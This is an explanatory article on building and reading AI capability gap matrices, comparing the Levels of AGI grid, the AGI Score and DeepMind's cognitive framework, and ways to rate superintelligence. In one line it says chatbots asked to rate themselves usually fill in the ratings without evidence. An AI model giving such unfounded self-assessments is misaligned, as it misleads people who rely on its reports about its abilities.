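# AI capability gap analysis: how to build and read matrices that rate systems against AGI and superintelligence criteria

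## What is an AI capability gap matrix?

An AI capability gap matrix is a table that lists the abilities a general or superintelligent AI would need and rates how far one or more existing systems are from each. The target is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across cognitive abilities. In some tables, the target is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive domains.

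Each row of the table lists one criterion, which is an ability or achievement that the target is said to require. Each column represents a system, and each cell gives that system's rating on that criterion. In the invented example below, the ratings are the percentage of test tasks that each system completes correctly, and an extra column gives the percentage for a typical adult.

| Criterion | Typical adult | System A | System B |
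|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75% | 95% | 70% |
| Reading comprehension | 85% | 90% | 70% |
| Planning | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Long-term memory | 80% | 15% | 55% |

The threshold for AGI here is the typical adult's score, and a gap is how far a system falls below it. System A has no gap in mathematics or reading, a gap of 10 points in planning and a gap of 65 points in long-term memory. System B falls short on every row, by 5, 15, 5 and 25 points. Which system is closer to AGI depends on how one reads the table. System A meets two criteria and System B meets none, but System B's largest gap is much smaller. Both systems average 65%, so the average hides these differences.

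Published tables vary in layout. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists systems in rows and ten abilities in columns. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) has performance levels in rows and two columns, narrow and general, with example systems named in the cells.

### Where the term AGI came from

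Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off an arms race. He meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain, able to reason with general knowledge and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud expected AI to develop in "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

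The term spread from a separate suggestion by Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for Goertzel. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI. He thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he had reservations about the word "general" because no real system will ever be good at everything.

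The meaning of "AGI" has since drifted. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI therefore arrived with language models, and that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. Readers of a matrix have to find out which sense its maker meant.

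### Why neither target has an agreed test

Whether an AI system matches humans depends on which humans, tasks and conditions are used for the comparison. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tried to show how much these choices matter by testing one claim against several definitions of AGI, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions that count task performance supported the claim, but those based on graded levels of capability, psychometric tests or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so any single verdict is open to dispute. That does not undermine the broader argument that people who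 use different criteria for AGI may still disagree after learning more about the system.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. That is a reason to use a table with many rows, though people must still agree on which rows to include.

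Superintelligence raises the same questions, and under both definitions below, test-makers also lack their usual yardstick, a person who already performs at the level in question. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, requires the system to outperform the collective expertise of humanity. This is a far higher bar, since no individual comes near what large groups of experts can do together.

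### Four kinds of rating

System A's 60% on planning could go into the table in four different forms, and they do not all permit the same arithmetic.

The simplest rating is a met/not met mark. System A scores below the typical adult's 70%, so it gets "not met". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, drew up a list of this kind with ten very different tasks; according to the AGI Society, they said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Readers can count these marks, but the marks don't show how far a system falls short. A system that misses by one point gets the same mark as one that can't begin the task.

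An ordinal level keeps some of that information. Morris and colleagues use named levels, including Competent (level 2), Expert (level 3) and Virtuoso (level 4), for performance at or above the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, respectively. The level numbers are easy to misread because they rank performance without measuring the differences between levels. The step from level 2 to level 3 spans 40 percentile points and the step from level 3 to level 4 spans 9, so a system that rises one level a year isn't necessarily improving at a steady pace.

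You can meaningfully subtract one percentage of tasks completed from another as long as the tasks stay the same. If System A goes from 60% to 70%, it now completes ten more tasks in every hundred. Hendrycks and colleagues give up to ten points for each ability. In mathematics, they gave 4 to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 10 to GPT-5, from 2025. But a percentage describes only one list of tasks. Adding fifty easy questions to the list would raise every score, even though no system had changed. Completing 60% of the tasks also doesn't mean having 60% of the ability, because the remaining tasks may be much harder.

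A percentile gives the share of a group of people that a system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues propose to measure it by giving the same tasks to the system and a large human sample. The result depends on who is in the sample. Suppose that 100 of a town's 1,000 adults speak French, and that an AI system writes French better than half of them. The system is at the 50th percentile of French speakers but the 95th percentile of all adults, because it also outperforms the 900 who don't speak French. Morris and colleagues would use the first figure, since they compare systems only with adults who have the skill, whereas Burnell and colleagues would draw a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

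Equal steps in percentile, like equal steps in level, are not equal steps in score, because people often cluster around the middle of a scale. On a bell curve, moving from the 98th percentile to the 99th takes about as large a gain in score as moving from the 50th to the 60th. Percentiles also stop at the best person in the sample, which makes them poorly suited to measuring superintelligence.

### From a test to a cell in the table

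Many ratings start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Interpreting the score requires a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues want those people to work under the same conditions as the AI, with the same instructions and access to tools.

A model's test score can depend heavily on the software around it, known as the harness, which determines what the model sees, remembers and can use. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which the player explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions in words. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness from ARC Prize, the test's maker, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. If a matrix gives only one of these scores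 and doesn't name the harness, readers can't tell which setup produced it, even though the two results differ by 37 points.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect recall instead of the reasoning the test was meant to measure, so Burnell and colleagues recommend private questions that developers have not seen. An uncontaminated test can still have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. For example, they note that if a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the score measures how well it searches.

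Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that top systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. Brockman announced on September 3, 2026 that ARC-AGI-3 had reached this point. ARC Prize had cautioned against treating saturation of the test as proof of AGI. Information Age quotes Walsh making a similar point, that the benchmark covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of what people can do.

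Jaggedness, the last of these terms, describes a whole column. It means that a system's abilities are very uneven compared with a typical human's, as in System A above. Hendrycks and colleagues recorded a real case in GPT-5, which earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero out of ten for storing new long-term memories. A high score in one intellectual skill predicts the others much less reliably in AI systems than in people, so a table needs a separate row for each skill.

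### Who makes these tables, and what for

Laboratories, academics and non-profit organisations all make capability gap matrices. Two of the works described so far come from Google DeepMind, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led the team behind *A Definition of AGI* (Fortune, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body, grades AI on its own capability scales. Individuals such as Aguirre also publish tables. Anyone can ask a chatbot to rate itself against a list of criteria, and it will usually fill in the cells even if it has no evidence for the ratings.

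Forecasters want a definite target because their answers vary widely without one. In a 2023 survey cited by Aguilera Briones, AI researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the full automation of labour, they gave even odds by 2116. The 69-year gap between two such similar achievements came from the wording of the questions, though progress since then has made both dates look outdated.

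A matrix could give policymakers a clear criterion on which to base a rule. Morris and colleagues list this among the purposes of their levels, alongside risk assessment and comparison between models. Researchers can use the empty or low rows to decide what to work on next. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), and began building new tests with outside academics.

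Money and publicity also influence how AGI is defined. Keep the Future Human mentions leaked documents showing that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that would make OpenAI $100 billion, a criterion that doesn't measure cognitive ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed when Information Age put this to him, but suggested that the term was less meaningless to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds.

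## How do the main frameworks define and grade general intelligence?

The invented matrix above used four arbitrary criteria. Anyone who builds a real one has to justify its criteria, and three research groups have done so at length. Morris and colleagues sort AI systems into levels. Hendrycks and colleagues award points for ten abilities and add them to get an "AGI Score". Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a large sample of people on ten faculties (broad mental abilities such as attention and memory).

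### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so it shouldn't require consciousness or resemblance to the brain. It should require both breadth and skill. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that a model isn't yet good enough if it can attempt code or mathematics but often gets them wrong. The tasks should be cognitive, so a system doesn't need a robot body, and should include metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

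Showing that a system can do the work should also be enough, whether or not anyone deploys it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but a system might be capable of such work and never do it, for legal or ethical reasons. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if such tasks are hard to score automatically. Finally, a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI, as the standard levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars.

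These stages became the rows of a grid with two columns. One column is for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
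| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |

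The row above these, Superhuman, is for systems that outperform everyone. The comparison group changes from unskilled people at level 1 to adults who have the relevant skill at level 2.

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots such as ChatGPT as Emerging AGI overall because they judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and questions of fact.

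People with different definitions of AGI can use the same grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to Emerging AGI. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, is closest to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's is closest to Virtuoso AGI. People who disagree about whether a chatbot is AGI may therefore still agree on its level.

The 2023 placements were estimates, and the reasoning behind at least one of them doesn't fit the definition of its level. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But an Expert system has to match the 90th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, and most people can't draw well, so beating them doesn't show that DALL-E 2 could beat nine out of ten trained illustrators. They didn't rate it Virtuoso because it sometimes drew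 hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced garbled text. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the prompts that brought out its best work.

Morris and colleagues did not build a test. They left open which tasks should count, how many a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. A system's level could easily depend on the pass mark. Suppose a system is Competent at 60 out of 100 tasks and Emerging at the other 40. It is Competent AGI if "most tasks" means a simple majority, but still Emerging AGI if the phrase means 90%. Morris and colleagues expected the eventual figure to be very high but below 100%, since individual people don't perform consistently at everything either. They also thought no fixed list could cover everything a general system can do, so testers would have to keep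 adding tasks.

### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. People are the only existing example of general intelligence, so the researchers based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test results.

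The theory relies on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. For example, if people who are good at one kind of number puzzle are usually good at other kinds, the puzzles may draw on a shared ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly.

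Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a maximum of ten points. A system with all 100 points would be AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
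| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without relying on learned routines | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information while using it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
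| Visual processing | Interpreting, reasoning about and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in the first three rows, where large amounts of training data help most. Its biggest gain over GPT-4 was in on-the-spot reasoning. Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage. The tests for this ability take place in a new session so that the system can't look back at the earlier conversation. In one test, the tester shows the system several faces with names, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks it to name the faces.

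The score leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so a system with 100 points might not be able to do every job. It is also out of date as a guide to current AI, since Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website in August 2026.

### How a system earns its points

Each ability has several parts with their own tests. On-the-spot reasoning has five:

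| Part | Maximum | Main test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Raven's Progressive Matrices, in words and in pictures | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 90% on Natural Plan and on PlanBench BlocksWorld | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 | 0 |
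| **Total** | **10** | | **0** | **7** |

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe or want. In one question, Mary picks up a can with mouldy crisps inside and walks to the cashier. The system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. In the card-sorting test, the test-taker learns a sorting rule only from being told "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes without warning.

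Induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, has the most detailed scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. They keep two sets private to prevent contamination, and average the system's percentiles on the two. A system gets no points below the 50th percentile of the human population, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points from the 90th upwards. The testers do this once with verbal descriptions of the puzzles and once with pictures, for a maximum of four points.

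This rule discards a lot of information. A system at the 51st percentile gets the same point as one at the 89th. GPT-5's two points for induction could mean that it was moderately good with both words and pictures, or excellent with one and below average with the other. These would be very different gaps, but they look the same in the table.

Some parts of the score also require little breadth. A system can get both points for general knowledge of science by being proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, even if it knows nothing about the third. Proficiency means the top grade in the Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of university-level courses in secondary school.

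Passing a test doesn't always earn a system the points. The marks for theory of mind and planning are minimum requirements, so a grader could still withhold the points from a system that reached them. The marks for deduction and adaptation are enough to earn the points, but only if the grader has checked that the system didn't memorise the answers and can cope with variations. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score as a list of tasks that anyone can assess with the best tests available at the time, which they expected would help it outlast any fixed benchmark. They acknowledge the drawback that two graders may give the same system different scores.

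The pass marks come from several groups of people. Those for deduction and theory of mind are human-level scores on the benchmarks used. The top Advanced Placement grade usually puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the full set of tests to a sample of people, so there is no measured score for a well-educated adult.

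A typical well-educated adult would probably score less than 100 on the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues. Someone with a university degree who never studied calculus would lose two points in mathematics. Someone at the 60th percentile on both forms of Raven's matrices would get two points out of four for induction, the same as GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100 describes a person who has mastered everything on the list, not an ordinary graduate. GPT-5 therefore fell 43 points short of an unusually accomplished person, and probably fell less far short of a typical well-educated adult.

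### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues argued in 2026 that earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including the AGI Score, didn't cover the full breadth of human cognition or robustly compare systems with people. They drew their own list of cognitive abilities from across psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science rather than from a single theory of intelligence.

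Eight of the ten faculties are basic building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal, and include planning, suppressing a habitual response and switching between tasks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these faculties. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

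Their protocol for rating a system has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, because a system may do well or badly at a task just because of how it is set out. An independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.
2. The testers give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults.
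3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The ten percentiles make up its cognitive profile.

If a system scores below the median of the human sample on one faculty, such as attention, Burnell and colleagues would call this a significant weakness and expect the system to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny because no sample captures the full range of human ability. They don't say which of these profiles would count as AGI.

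Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a standard well above a typical person's profile. Half of the sample is below the median on any one faculty, so at least half of the people have a "significant weakness" somewhere. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. The real figure would be higher because people's abilities tend to be correlated. A system with one faculty below the median is therefore not necessarily less general than most people.

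Burnell and colleagues have not yet rated a real system in this way. The three profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems, and several faculties still lacked the tests needed to profile real ones.

### What the Kaggle competition produced

To help fill these gaps, Google DeepMind held a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. Burnell and colleagues announced it in March 2026 and gave entrants a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000. An entrant's write-up, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), explains the competition's premise that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a good score may not show that a model can solve a new problem.

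*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, two sets of simple turn-based games that won a prize for executive functions. In the farm games, the player chooses each turn between gathering resources by hand and building a farm that will produce them later. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a new strategy. In one run, a Claude Haiku model had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was "a critical mistake", but kept building to finish what it had started.

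In the battle games, the player has three creatures and must find out which are effective against the opponent's. Qwen3-30B, a small model, found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing its other creatures until about turn 13. The rules then reversed, and it failed to adapt. Five people who tried the games found them easy.

These examples show failures of planning and flexibility that a general benchmark might miss. But five testers are far from the large, representative sample the protocol requires, so Turn Bench can't yet give a system a percentile. Its designer also acknowledged that the results might change with different prompts, and that a low score might reflect poor effort by the model rather than poor ability.

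Another entry, GAUGE, tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It won one of the grand prizes, according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The piece also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated, but it doesn't identify the entry or give any evidence beyond the complaints.

### How the choice of criteria changes the result

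The three frameworks differ in what they rate and whom they compare it with.

| | Levels of AGI | AGI Score | DeepMind's cognitive framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of rating | One of six levels | Points out of 100 | A percentile for each faculty |
| Criteria | No fixed list of tasks | Ten abilities with equal weight | Ten faculties, shown separately |
| Human comparison | Mostly adults with the relevant skill | Pass marks from various tests | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
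| Speed | Not a separate criterion | One of the ten abilities | Measured alongside the faculties |
| Metacognition | Part of being general | Not a separate ability | One of the ten faculties |
| Systems rated | Examples from 2023 | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None |

Speed counts in the AGI Score but not in Burnell and colleagues' framework. The AGI Score gives one point each for ten kinds of speed, including reaction time and moving a pointer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic speed. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters, since a self-driving car has to notice hazards in time, but they don't treat it as a faculty because it also depends on hardware and network connections. A company could raise its model's AGI Score by running it on faster chips, without changing the model. Removing speed would make little difference to the scores of GPT-4, which would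 stay at 27%, and GPT-5, which would rise from 57% to 60% (54 of 90 points).

Metacognition is harder to compare. Burnell and colleagues include in it knowing one's limitations, judging how likely an answer is to be right, and noticing and correcting errors. The AGI Score's closest equivalent is the part of long-term memory retrieval that tests for hallucinations, or invented facts. One question asks for Napoleon's main strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of four on this part. The AGI Score therefore measures one result of poor self-monitoring, but none of its ten columns rates metacognition itself.

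Theory of mind appears in all three frameworks under different headings. Morris and colleagues list it with metacognition, Hendrycks and colleagues put it in on-the-spot reasoning, and Burnell and colleagues put it in social cognition. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, but in the DeepMind framework it is one part of reasoning and one part of problem solving. A big improvement in mathematics could raise a system's AGI Score by as much as ten points while hardly changing its DeepMind profile.

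The frameworks also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues would rate the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same tools for the comparison. They admit that a model would then seem to become more intelligent when someone connected it to better software. Hendrycks and colleagues turn tools off for many tests. They regard some common uses of tools as "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model may search the web because it can't reliably recall facts, or reread a very long conversation because it can't form lasting memories. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

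A buyer who only wants to know whether a product works should probably prefer a rating of the whole system, while a researcher trying to find out what the model itself lacks would learn more with the tools off. As with the harness, whoever builds the matrix has to record whether the tools were on, because a product that saves notes between sessions could get very different ratings for memory depending on that choice.

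### Does a map of human abilities fit machines?

Both lists of ten come from research on people, and the AGI Score also adapts tests that psychologists designed for people. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should first check whether such tests are suitable for computers, since many may not measure the same thing in a machine. Aguilera Briones makes a similar objection to the AGI Score. Standardised tests have fixed procedures, which help different testers get the same result, but this doesn't establish construct validity for AI systems. It also doesn't establish measurement invariance, which means that the same score reflects the same level of ability in people and AI systems.

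Spelling is one example of how invariance can fail. One reading task in the AGI Score is to count the letter "r" in "raspberry". An adult who couldn't do this would probably have trouble reading. But language models receive text in chunks called tokens, which may contain several letters, so they can fail at spelling for reasons that have little to do with comprehension. GPT-4 scored zero for recognising letters but got full marks for writing essays.

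In a working memory test, people have to hold a short list of words in mind to repeat it, whereas a language model can still refer to the list in its input while it answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but that result doesn't show that they have the ability the test measures in people.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. On-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts people's performance on other cognitive tests, which might justify giving it extra weight, but they gave it the same ten points as everything else because the relationship may not hold in AI systems. They also point readers to psychologists' criticisms of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory itself.

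Equal weights don't settle where to draw the lines between abilities, though. The theory's categories come from patterns in human scores, and AI skills may form different groups. The most important example is memory, which takes up three of the ten rows in the AGI Score: working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. GPT-5 got 8 of the 30 points in these rows, so they account for 22 of its 43 missing points. Burnell and colleagues doubt that the distinction between short-term and long-term memory is relevant to AI, because it describes mechanisms in the human brain. Their framework has one memory faculty, which covers how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately, and it places working memory under executive functions. GPT-5's inability to form lasting memories was a gap under either framework, but the number of rows in which memory problems appear depends on a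 theory of human intelligence.

A list based on human abilities can also leave out abilities that people don't have. Burnell and colleagues give the example of lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They expect AI systems to develop other abilities that don't fit the list's ten faculties, and describe the list as a starting point. They made one exception by including direct perception of text, since people can take in text only through senses such as sight or touch.

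Ignoring psychology would not clearly improve a definition of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have largely debated general intelligence without using research on human intelligence tests, which already includes a definition of the term. If AGI means matching people, a list of human abilities is a reasonable place to start. For example, a system that can't remember yesterday's conversation falls short of a human in that respect, whatever the cause.

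The objection is stronger when someone uses a rating to predict how a system will perform at other tasks. Decades of research connect people's test results with their professional success, but little such research exists for language models, as *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* points out. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complex dealings with people. They acknowledge that these predictions still need testing.

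## How can superintelligence be rated when no human reaches it?

Comparing AI systems with people stops being informative once the systems outperform everyone in the sample. Suppose 1,000 people and two AI systems attempt the same 100 problems, and the best person solves 80. System C solves 81 and System D solves 99. Both get the top percentile, although D is much better. Their raw scores still show the difference, but if both systems later solve all 100 problems, evaluators need harder ones to tell them apart. When no person can solve the harder problems, it is difficult to know the right answers or to say what score would count as superintelligent.

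*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calls designing a practical test of general superhuman intelligence "an unsolved open problem." Until such a test exists, people who rate systems against superintelligence have to use substitutes.

### Outperforming every human

One option is to compare systems with the best human. In the grid by Morris and colleagues, level 5 (Superhuman) is for systems that outperform 100% of humans, and a general system at that level would be a superintelligence. Their 2023 examples of narrow systems at level 5 include Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

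Nobody can test all humans, so in practice a rater compares the system with the best people known. This is easy in chess, where tournaments identify the best players, but harder for a skill like giving good advice, which has no world ranking. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* criticises the "100% of humans" standard as abstract and hard to measure. The OECD's five-level scales end at the full range of human ability, so a human-level system and a superintelligent one would both get the top rating on every scale.

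Level 5 has a similar problem, because a program that barely beats the world chess champion and one that always beats that program both count as superhuman. Raters can separate them by having them play each other. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available game points, whether the players are people or programs. Genewein and colleagues suggest contests as one way to test systems beyond human level, but few of the abilities in a typical matrix can be turned into a game with a winner.

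Morris and colleagues compare systems with individuals, whereas Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so at least ten times faster. They also limit the experts to the technology of 2010. Otherwise, the human baseline would keep rising as people got better tools, and the experts could even build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. This definition makes the target clearer, but nobody is going to assemble such a group to measure the baseline.

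Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it made practically no difference to its performance. Testers could check this on a particular task by running the system with and without human help. The researchers rejected this as their main definition, partly because it might be an even stricter standard if people could use AI to keep improving their own abilities.

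### Faster, larger or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

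In a related distinction, the OECD calls AI quantitatively superhuman if it does things people can also do, but faster, more accurately or with more data, and qualitatively superhuman if it has abilities people lack. Quantitatively superhuman performance is common at the bottom of the OECD's scales, which covers solved problems such as retrieving information with a search engine. It is therefore weak evidence that a system is close to superintelligence.

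A human baseline still works for quantitative comparisons. If a system translates a contract as well as a good translator, but in three seconds instead of three hours, the translator's work provides the standard for quality, and speed can be compared by timing both. With qualitatively new abilities, the human score is zero, so any success beats it. Morris and colleagues give communicating with animals as a possible example. A system that could understand a few dolphin calls might count as superhuman at that task while being very bad at it by any other standard.

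### A score with no human ceiling

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that doesn't refer to people. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. The best strategy with fair coins is always to guess one, but an intelligent agent should notice if the coins are biased and adjust.

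An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, with more weight on simpler environments:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)**

- **π** (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment.
- **Σ** (sigma) means that one adds up the results for all environments that a computer program can describe.
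- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- **Υ(π)** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Here is the calculation for an invented world with only three environments:

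| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Y | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Z | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.275** | **0.281** |

Agent B wins narrowly. Its perfect result in Z adds only 0.03 to its total because Z is complex.

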